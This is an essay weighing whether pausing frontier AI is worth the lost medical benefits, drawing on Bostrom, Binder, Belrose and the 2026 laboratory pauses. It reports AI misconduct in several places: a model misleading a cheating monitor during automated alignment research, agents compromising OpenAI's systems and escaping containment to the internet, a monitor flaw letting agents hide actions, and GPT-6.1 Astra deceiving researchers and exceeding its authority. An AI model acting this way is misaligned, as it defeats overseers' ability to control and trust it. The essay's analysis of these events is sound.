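The break-even figures change completely if people who do not exist yet also count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, could support about 10^23 people. He calculated that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. At that rate, a ten-year delay would lose more than 3 × 10^21.

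Human extinction would lose far more of the future than a ten-year delay, even though the losses from delay sound like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, and ten years is only a hundred-millionth of one billion. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1 percent of a billion. On this impersonal view, if the risk were 20 percent, reducing it by less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough to justify a ten-year wait.

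The conclusion depends on adding up everyone's welfare and giving lives in the distant future about the same weight as lives today. It also depends on the delay leaving humanity's eventual future just as good. During a delay of ten million years, our descendants might come to care about very different things, but this is hardly a worry over ten years.

People who give equal weight to those now alive and to humanity's long future would accept the ten-year wait if it cut a 20 percent risk to about 17 percent. That is easier to reach than 13.5 percent, but it would still require researchers to make real progress.

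Bostrom did not claim in his 2003 essay that everyone should put safety first. He wrote that, on a person-affecting view, extinction would be a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease if nobody now alive could live long enough to share in this future. If some people could, speed would matter more, because they would need advanced medicine before they died of old age. His 2026 model develops this part of the essay, so it is less of a reversal than Haggstrom's criticism implies.

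### The dead keep no options

Deaths during a pause are also irreversible, since a patient who dies in the third year cannot benefit from advances made by the tenth. The OECD describes a similar problem with climate change. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they could never recover, but the warming in the meantime may be permanent. Governments have to compare the irreversible losses on both sides.

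The ten-year calculation accounts for the 620 million deaths, which lower the chance of surviving to benefit from 90 percent to 83. But it obscures who is harmed. Humanity and the survivors keep their options, while the people who die lose theirs for a safer launch that benefits only the survivors.

Pause advocates can fairly reply that extinction is much worse. If hundreds of millions of people died over ten years, billions of others would still be able to build AI, use it and have children, whereas nobody could after extinction. But advocates who make this reply are admitting that waiting does terrible harm, which is easy to forget when someone says that the benefits can wait.

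### A pause that never ends

The option to launch later is worth something only if someone eventually uses it. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom warns that a short pause could turn into a "de facto permaban" that nobody chose. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Governments could likewise decide each year to wait another year. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single international body with wide discretion over timing. This is a problem for PauseAI, because a treaty strict enough to stop every dangerous project could also block safe ones.

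Temporary bans have ended in different ways. Biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within a few years. In 2014, the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the restriction in 2017. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what it said would be three months, and by 2023 it had closed all its nuclear power stations.

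On the person-affecting view, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can cancel the advantage of waiting. In the case where ten years of research cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent, a 4 percent chance would be enough if a successful launch let people live another 1,400 years. If it gave them about 117 years, as Amodei's forecast implies, the threshold would be about 7 percent. If research cut the risk to 5 percent instead, the thresholds would rise to about 9 and 15 percent. Many people would put the chance of a permanent pause higher than that, so this is a strong objection to a long pause with no clear end.

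On the impersonal view, a permanent pause would be a catastrophe, since Bostrom's definition includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. A thousand-year ban would not qualify, because it would be a trivial delay in a future of billions of years, though it would deny the benefits to everyone now alive. No treaty has lasted anywhere near a thousand years, so people who take this view can worry less about a permanent pause, even though they would lose the most from one.

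Pause advocates can also answer that a later generation could lift a ban, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Governments could make a permanent pause less likely by setting an end date or agreeing in advance on the tests a system must pass. But an end date might arrive before AI was safe, and a test could end the pause only if some system could pass it. Perhaps no system could meet PauseAI's demand for provable safety, in which case its pause would never end.

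### Other dangers during the wait

During a pause, people would still face nuclear war, engineered diseases and the misuse of existing AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers how long to wait if a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from such dangers. Waiting makes sense as long as safety research improves humanity's chances faster than the other dangers reduce them. If those dangers have a yearly chance b of causing extinction, and research cuts the risk of a launch by a fraction k each year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to:

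b / (b + k)

With b at 0.1 percent and k at 10 percent, this comes to about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, the wait would last about 30 years. The other dangers therefore limit the length of a pause but don't rule out a long one, though the 0.1 percent figure is an assumption. In the ten-year example, including these dangers would lower the break-even risk from 13.5 percent to about 12.6 percent.

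The model is less favorable to a permanent ban. If the other dangers never fall below some minimum, one of them will eventually destroy humanity, so Binder concludes that people should launch the system at some point, however dangerous it is. Stop AI could reply that a yearly risk of 0.1 percent leaves humanity about a thousand years on average, time people could use to reduce the other dangers by ordinary means. That would weaken the conclusion, but a permanent ban would still have to be safer than every future version of AI.

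Binder also points out that one country may be in more danger than humanity as a whole. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the risk fell to about 9 percent. If researchers then published a technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 8 percent, each launch would be safer, but that government might decide to launch when everyone else would be better off waiting. A pause could prevent this only if the most frightened government kept to it.

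### Catastrophes with survivors

Some benefits may survive a catastrophe that doesn't kill everyone. Bostrom notes in a 2026 paper that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so people could accept a higher risk of building one than they would accept of extinction.

This can make a large difference to the ten-year example. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 20 percent, but half of humanity would survive it and still receive the cures. Launching today would then give people a 90 percent chance of living to benefit. Waiting ten years would be better only if the takeover risk fell below about 5.4 percent, rather than below 13.5 percent.

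But it is generous to assume that a machine that had killed half of humanity would go on to look after the rest. Even if it did, the survivors would have lost control of their future. If they later decided that the launch had been a mistake, they could not take control back, so the irreversibility argument would still apply to them.

The argument is much weaker for disasters from which people could recover. An AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic might kill millions, but the survivors could change the rules, shut down the systems responsible and build safer ones. For these disasters, it may be reasonable to develop AI in steps and respond to what goes wrong, as Amodei proposes. Pause advocates who rely on irreversibility therefore need to say how much of the danger they estimate comes from disasters that would leave nobody able to respond.

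## What waiting would cost and what it would buy

A pause is worthwhile only if the gain in AI safety outweighs the deaths that medicine from frontier AI would have prevented. The break-even calculation assumed that a superintelligence would save everyone at once and that research would cut the risk by a chosen amount. The evidence on both points is limited to small trials and early experiments.

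During a pause, doctors and scientists would keep their narrow tools and the general models that companies have already built, unless Stop AI's demands were met. Medicine would therefore lose only the extra good that more capable models would have done.

### A lung drug from narrow AI

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and most patients die within a few years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to predict that blocking an enzyme called TNIK would reduce the scarring, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. The developers' 2024 paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that going from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug took roughly 18 months. A trial with 78 healthy volunteers then found the drug, now called rentosertib, safe enough to try on patients.

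The next trial, whose results came out in 2025, enrolled 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned them to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, while they continued their usual medicines. The main measure of benefit was how much air a patient could force out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

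This is encouraging, because the standard drugs only slow the loss of lung capacity. But each group had only about 18 people, and the best result from three dosing schedules probably overstates the drug's effect. The researchers designed the trial mainly to test safety, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer. A few people had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium. The developers planned a similar trial with 60 patients in the United States, and much larger ones would have to follow before doctors could prescribe the drug.

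Rentosertib supports PauseAI's claim that medicine can advance without more capable general models. But it is one unproven drug for one disease, so it is very little evidence of how many of the cures on Amodei's list narrow AI could deliver.

### What Claude found in the viruses

Anthropic offered an example from frontier AI in September 2026, when it announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* that Claude had found a previously unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

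The company's scientists had asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the search through 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours and picked out 20 candidates for a closer look. One copy noticed a repeating, CRISPR-like pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features that researchers chose in advance, so it can easily miss a pattern nobody thought to look for.

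Anthropic's staff then did the laboratory work and found that the repeats were very active when the virus infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria and seemed to produce a set of distinct RNAs. They do not yet know what the system does. Amodei told the UN Security Council the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new way to edit genes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. In the same speech he predicted "profound progress in the near future" against ancient diseases.

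Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his unpublished doctoral research described "essentially the same finding". His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), and he had put drafts of his dissertation and other analyses into his private Claude account. He told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work, and the company did not respond to CNN's request for comment. He thought it more likely that the company's scientists had known more and guided the search more closely than the announcement suggested (interview in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

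The dispute affects how much the world would have lost without the frontier model. If Mestre's group had already found the system, a pause would not have prevented the discovery, though it might have delayed its publication. A Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system. But Mestre used Claude extensively in his own research, so his work does not show what biologists would have achieved without general models. And even if Claude only repeated his finding, it saved time, because its search took 21 hours and an expert's would take weeks or months.

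Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks AI is very good at finding rare things in large amounts of data and less good at imaginative breakthroughs. He points out that four of the six people who wrote the Anthropic paper are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed that Claude had used its own judgement about what was interesting, but said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

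The model involved, Claude Mythos 5, already exists, so Anthropic's biologists could keep using it to search for other enzymes if a pause began now. A pause that began in 2023 would have prevented Anthropic from building it, but an enzyme system with no known function is weak evidence that patients would have suffered. Nobody knows how much more the next few generations of models would find. Amodei expects the great gains to come from a virtual biologist far more capable than Mythos 5, and we can't tell from Mythos 5 or rentosertib whether he is right.

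### From a discovery to a patient

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and those that succeed usually take six to ten years from the first trial to approval. Small early trials test safety and look for signs of benefit, then trials with hundreds or thousands of patients test whether the drug works. Regulators approved the first medicine based on CRISPR in 2023, 11 years after researchers showed that they could use it to cut DNA at a place of their choosing.

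Faster discovery removes only part of this delay. Suppose finding a drug and preparing it for trials normally takes four years, and the trials take another eight. If AI cut the first stage to 18 months, patients would get the drug after 9.5 years instead of 12. Even if AI eliminated the first stage, they would still wait eight years.

AI could help more by choosing better drugs. If two in ten drugs succeeded in trials instead of one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, although no trial would be any shorter. Amodei hopes that drugs will also work so well that small, quick trials can prove it, and for some diseases he may be right. That has not yet happened with rentosertib, whose developers saved time at the start but then put it into ordinary trials.

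Robots could speed up the laboratory work, but Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that they are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. In Anthropic's laboratory, people still run all the experiments.

Long drug trials would delay the harm from a pause. If a drug discovered today could not reach patients for eight years, almost nobody who dies in the next eight years would die because researchers had stopped discovering drugs with new frontier models. But a two-year pause that delayed every later drug by two years would eventually deprive two years' worth of patients of those drugs, so the laboratories can fairly say that slow trials only postpone the harm.

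A pause in drug discovery would do less harm if AI already produced more good candidates than hospitals could test. Trials need doctors, money and willing patients, so the pause would partly just shorten the queue of drugs waiting for them. But a better general model might help a doctor diagnose a patient next month, without a long drug trial first. People could lose such benefits almost as soon as a pause began.

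### Belrose's history of safety research

A pause would serve its advocates' purpose only if researchers could use the time to make AI safer. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would slow safety research too. Researchers need to test ideas on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it, and she thought a pause would limit them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.

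Belrose pointed out that until OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people who worried about AI had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and she thinks they achieved little at best and spread several misleading ideas. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. Once capable language models existed, researchers learned to train them on people's judgements and to use AI-written criticism to improve their answers. Belrose expected a pause to bring back the earlier stagnation, with plausible theories becoming orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

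Her account of the 2010s is broadly fair, but the lack of good models was not the only problem. Very few people worked on AI safety then, and they had little money. Some people who debated her essay also thought the early theorists got several things right. Others doubted that the later progress was what it seemed, since a model might learn to be polite to people who have power over it while keeping different aims.

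A pause today would also leave researchers much better equipped than in 2019, or even 2023, because they could still study models that deceive people, cheat in tests and break into other companies' computers. Pause advocates reply to Belrose that safety work can continue on these models. There is plenty left to explain, since Amodei himself says that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside them.

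Belrose has a better argument about how a pause would work in practice. She thinks that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, because methods that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful. Regulators who wanted to stop capabilities research might have to approve alignment research, and approval takes time. The companies might also cut their safety teams if they could no longer sell better models every few months. A government could exempt safety research or pay for it, but a pause would not do either automatically.

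### Ten failures and 28 researchers

AI may now be able to do some safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, seeking power and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, they asked a team of five copies of Claude to find a way to train a small, freely available model to behave better.

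Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up. A second AI system checked the code for rule-breaking. The copy then trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score before trying again, for up to 48 hours. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

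A method's overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, which is zero if the model shows no improvement on one of them. If a method achieved half of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 33 percent, but its geometric mean would be zero. Claude therefore could not succeed by training the model to pass one particular test. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

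The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on a test that Claude had never optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But they did not come close to eliminating every problem. In extra experiments on flattery, the complete system achieved only 23 to 29 percent of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each researcher had up to eight hours. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and Claude took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the human idea. Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

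The contest was very unequal. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while Claude could try repeatedly. Claude's result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they do not consider it a direct comparison. Two of the three work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models can make AI safer, though they have published their code and tests for others to check.

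In a further experiment, closer to the problem the laboratories face, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released. If weaker models can reliably align stronger ones, each generation might help make the next one safe, as the laboratories hope.

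Both sides can use these results. Amodei could say they show why safety needs frontier models, since a weaker AI would probably have been a worse researcher. Pause advocates could answer that Opus 4.8 already exists and that most of the models it improved were tiny. The main ones had about two to seven billion parameters, whereas PauseAI's 2024 proposal set its limit at a trillion. Researchers could have done nearly all of this work during a pause, and could now do much more of it.

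Pause advocates can also cite Chen and colleagues' warning that the most serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, so each experiment to study them could take that long. Researchers get quicker feedback on whether a model has become more capable, so capability may improve faster than alignment. If so, a pause on capability would give safety research a chance to catch up.

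### Mistakes that nobody notices

Deception and flattery are comparatively easy to study because researchers already have tests for them. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a superintelligence will remain loyal once it can take over. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to research that lacks such a test, where people have to judge the answers themselves.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways automated safety research could fail. The AI might sabotage the work. It might find no solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Or it might produce convincing research containing errors that neither people nor other AI systems detect. Developers would then launch a dangerous system, believing they had made it safe.

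Even the easy tasks showed hints of the first problem. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that Claude tried. In most of them Claude resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. But Claude was not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined AI might evade it.

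Undetected errors in automated research would be bad for pause advocates as well as for the laboratories. If ten years of this research made developers more confident without making AI safer, the pause would have delayed AI's benefits and achieved nothing. A pause would still give researchers more time to find the errors, and without one companies might rush to rely on the same research.

### The jump after a pause

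If hardware kept improving during a pause, AI capabilities could jump when the pause ended. This problem, called a hardware overhang or compute overhang, could undo part of what the pause had gained. Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such sudden jumps. When AI improves gradually, researchers can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones, but a sudden jump would skip the models in between.

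A shorter pause would produce a smaller jump. At the rate Belrose uses, the computing power a dollar buys would grow about 1.7-fold in two years, compared with 16-fold in ten. If training methods also improved as fast as in the image-recognition study Aguirre cites, the two gains together would give companies about 11 times as much effective computing power after a two-year pause. That estimate is probably too high, because researchers develop many of these methods by training large models, which a pause would prevent.

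Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the limits in stages. After a ten-year pause, they might double the permitted computing power every six months, as long as the latest models passed their tests. It would then take two years to release the 16-fold improvement in chips. Belrose replies that this is still faster than the ten years it would have taken without a pause, and she doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. Both points are reasonable, but two years of compulsory testing might be safer than ten years of racing in which nobody could make companies stop to test.

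A pause that banned only training would not stop existing models from becoming more powerful, because cheaper chips would let them try many answers to a problem and check their own work. Restricting improvements in chips, as PauseAI wants, would help, but with the drawbacks for hospitals and other users described earlier. Chipmakers might also invest less in better AI chips if their largest customers could not use them to train bigger models, but nobody knows how much less.

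A very short pause would cause little overhang but might not achieve much. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, and critics pointed out that companies might spend at least that long preparing for their next big training run anyway.

### The missing rate

Narrow tools and existing models could make a pause much easier to justify. In the earlier example, a launch today carried a 20 percent risk, and research had to reduce that risk by almost 4 percent a year to justify a ten-year pause. If these tools saved half of the people who would otherwise die during the pause, a reduction of about 1.7 percent a year would be enough. But nobody has measured what share of those deaths the tools could prevent, or how many more a new generation of frontier models would prevent.

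Nobody has measured how fast the risk of catastrophe falls with each year of safety research. Chen and colleagues measured how much less often small models misbehaved in tests. A method that removes a quarter of a model's deception might reduce the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone by a quarter, or hardly at all, because the remaining deception could be the dangerous kind. Bostrom's rates of 1, 10 or 90 percent a year are assumptions, and so is the 4 percent that a ten-year pause would need to beat.

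Researchers could measure part of this by taking an old model every year, applying the latest safety methods to it and testing it for failures that those methods were not designed to fix. This would show whether the methods were improving, and how quickly, but researchers would still have to use judgement to relate the results to the risk of extinction. They could also survey experts on the risk of launching a superintelligence now and the risk of launching it after ten years of safety research. The familiar estimates, from 2 to 97 percent, give only one number for each person. An estimate of 20 percent does not show whether the person thinks waiting would reduce the risk to 5 percent or only to 19.

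## What restraint by single laboratories has achieved

Amodei has long argued that a company that paused alone would achieve little. Some evidence on this emerged in 2026, when several companies held back a model or stopped some of their training without waiting for an agreement. The training pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own models reached the internet or broke into other computer systems without permission.

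| Company | What it held back in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | From 7 April; the public later got successors with safeguards |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training of unreleased models | Several weeks; some training was still paused on 1 September |
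| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

Reinforcement learning is a training method that uses feedback to improve how a model behaves. Companies rely heavily on it to make models better at long tasks, so stopping it is a real sacrifice, though much smaller than stopping all work on new models.

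### Three weeks' lead

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic's competitor Google, received the model for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

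Anthropic expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with hacking abilities similar to Mythos's, but OpenAI did so in about three weeks. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 out of 10 attempts. Mythos had completed it in 3 out of 10, and no earlier model had finished it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance.

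Anthropic's lead may have been somewhat longer than this suggests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in later tests a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. Still, the world would have had a model with fairly similar abilities within a month even if Anthropic had abandoned Mythos altogether, and this is the best evidence from 2026 for the laboratories' side.

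But Anthropic's restraint did not cause OpenAI to catch up. OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.5 well before April, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos without stopping its development. The episode shows how close the two companies were, but very little about what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had stopped training new models.

Anthropic's mistake about its own lead also matters because its scaling policy now makes pausing depend on having a lead. A company that can mistake a lead of a few weeks for one of at least six months may not know whether it has time to pause.

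The restriction was still useful. OpenAI placed strict limits on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave only vetted defenders access to models with fewer limits, so its release did not make the same abilities available to everyone. Meanwhile, Anthropic's partners could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers. This kind of restraint can protect people even if no rival slows down.

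This restraint also left the public with most of what the newer models can do. Anthropic later began to offer its most capable models in two forms, Mythos for vetted users and Fable, with safeguards, for everyone else. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research, compared with 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. The safeguards therefore made almost no difference on that test. These are the company's own figures, though, and it reports only the Mythos score for protein design, which is closer to medicine. American export controls also interrupted access to Mythos 5 for a time, so not all the restrictions were Anthropic's choice.

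### The summer pauses

OpenAI's first halt came abruptly on 20 July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. It also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in research, then allowed each kind of work to resume once it was secure enough.

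OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. *Path to Astra*, published in September, reported that OpenAI had restarted that run on 28 August. The company said the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how large these were. Monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

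The delays did not keep OpenAI's most important product off the market for long. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the first customers got the model on 3 September, 16 days after OpenAI announced the pause. Smaller training runs continued throughout the pause, which OpenAI stressed was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

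Belrose had warned that safety research would suffer during a pause. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which suggests that a company can protect this research if it wants to. But some of that work presumably had to wait too.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. OODA Loop reports that most of the training had resumed by then, while some awaited human review or better monitoring. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It still released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the disclosure, according to 9to5Mac.

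For part of the summer, the two leading companies were probably both holding back some training at the same time. This looks a little like the conditional pause that Trazzi had asked for, but neither company made its pause depend on the other's. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause, but Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with and would probably have paused even if OpenAI had not.

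Rivals also had little chance to join in. Altman mentioned a pause in training soon after the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI did not explain what it had stopped until mid-August. Anthropic told the public after most of its training had restarted, too late to learn whether other companies would have stopped as well.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the companies to do much more. In August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to remind them that their companies had promised to stop development if their models became too dangerous to control. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if a model reached a critical level of capability before strong safeguards were in place. The company treated Astra as possibly having reached that level in hacking, and responded with tighter security and partial pauses.

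### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again around 20 September. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until 23 October.

OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and cut off the models' internet access. The fixes were worth making whatever Anthropic or Google did, so a company can achieve something by stopping alone.

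It is less clear that 11 days were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous AI behaviour, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its main safeguards, but the two groups had not checked this.

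Better containment is also only part of safety. A company can repair a hole in its network in a few days, but researchers are unlikely to learn in that time how to make a model stop looking for holes. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the summer pause was a good sign. She said pacing should mean giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) expressed doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time under market pressure, and noted that several of OpenAI's leading safety staff had recently left.

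### A product OpenAI did not sell

A few days before resuming training, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

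This decision was more expensive than a short break in training. OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which many business customers want, and the news came out the day before its annual developer conference. Still, OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes a spokesperson as saying more would follow soon.

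Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned for a better Astra. OpenAI remained competitive despite the delay. It said the new version beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

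Critics can fairly cite a delay of several weeks against any laboratory that says it cannot wait at all. But it is weak evidence about the effects of a much longer delay, because customers who would wait a month for a better model might leave if they had to wait years.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, because few businesses want an assistant that misleads them and exceeds its authority. Both companies likewise needed to stop their agents from breaking into computers, including the companies' own. It is unclear from these decisions whether either company would give up a model that served its customers well but endangered everyone else.

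### The promise that rivals copied

Other companies quickly followed Amodei's pledge to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay. By the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI had signed a document at the White House. In it, they said they would work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, because the same incidents may have persuaded some of the other companies.

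The evaluators got very different kinds of access. Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays and already does business with. The choice was awkward because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine.

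Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much stronger. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

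OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but wrote that their access was "nothing like employee level". Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. METR will examine one large training run, and Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired accused it of retreating from Altman's pledge.

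Rivals copied the promise, though only in part. This gives some support to Amodei's "race to the top", and to critics who say that a company can change its rivals' behaviour by going first. But a company can let an evaluator into the building without delaying any model or losing its place among the leaders, so we should not expect rivals to copy a halt as readily.

According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and he cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Letting each company decide for itself when to wait may work when the danger is obvious to its own staff, but it leaves the public relying on the least careful company.

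The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the laboratories are wrong to describe their situation, as they often do, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they stopped. He argues that the danger is now so great that it is irrational for anyone at a leading laboratory to work on making AI more capable, and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to do so. Mowshowitz was not yet persuaded, but said that recent events had made him much less sure. The events of 2026 do not refute Irving, because no leading company publicly stopped and waited to see whether others would join it.

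### Four months

Rivals that sell access to their models could catch up, and so could developers that publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download and run the models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that these open models were about four months behind the frontier.

If every company at the frontier stopped and developers of open models continued at the same pace, anyone could have a model as capable as today's best in about four months. Nobody could recall it once it was released. Some of the strongest open models come from China, where an agreement among American companies would not apply.

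The four-month lag leaves room for longer pauses than any company took in 2026. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a tenth of that time. But the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted is three to six times as long as the lag, so the leaders could not safely take that much time unless open developers slowed down too.

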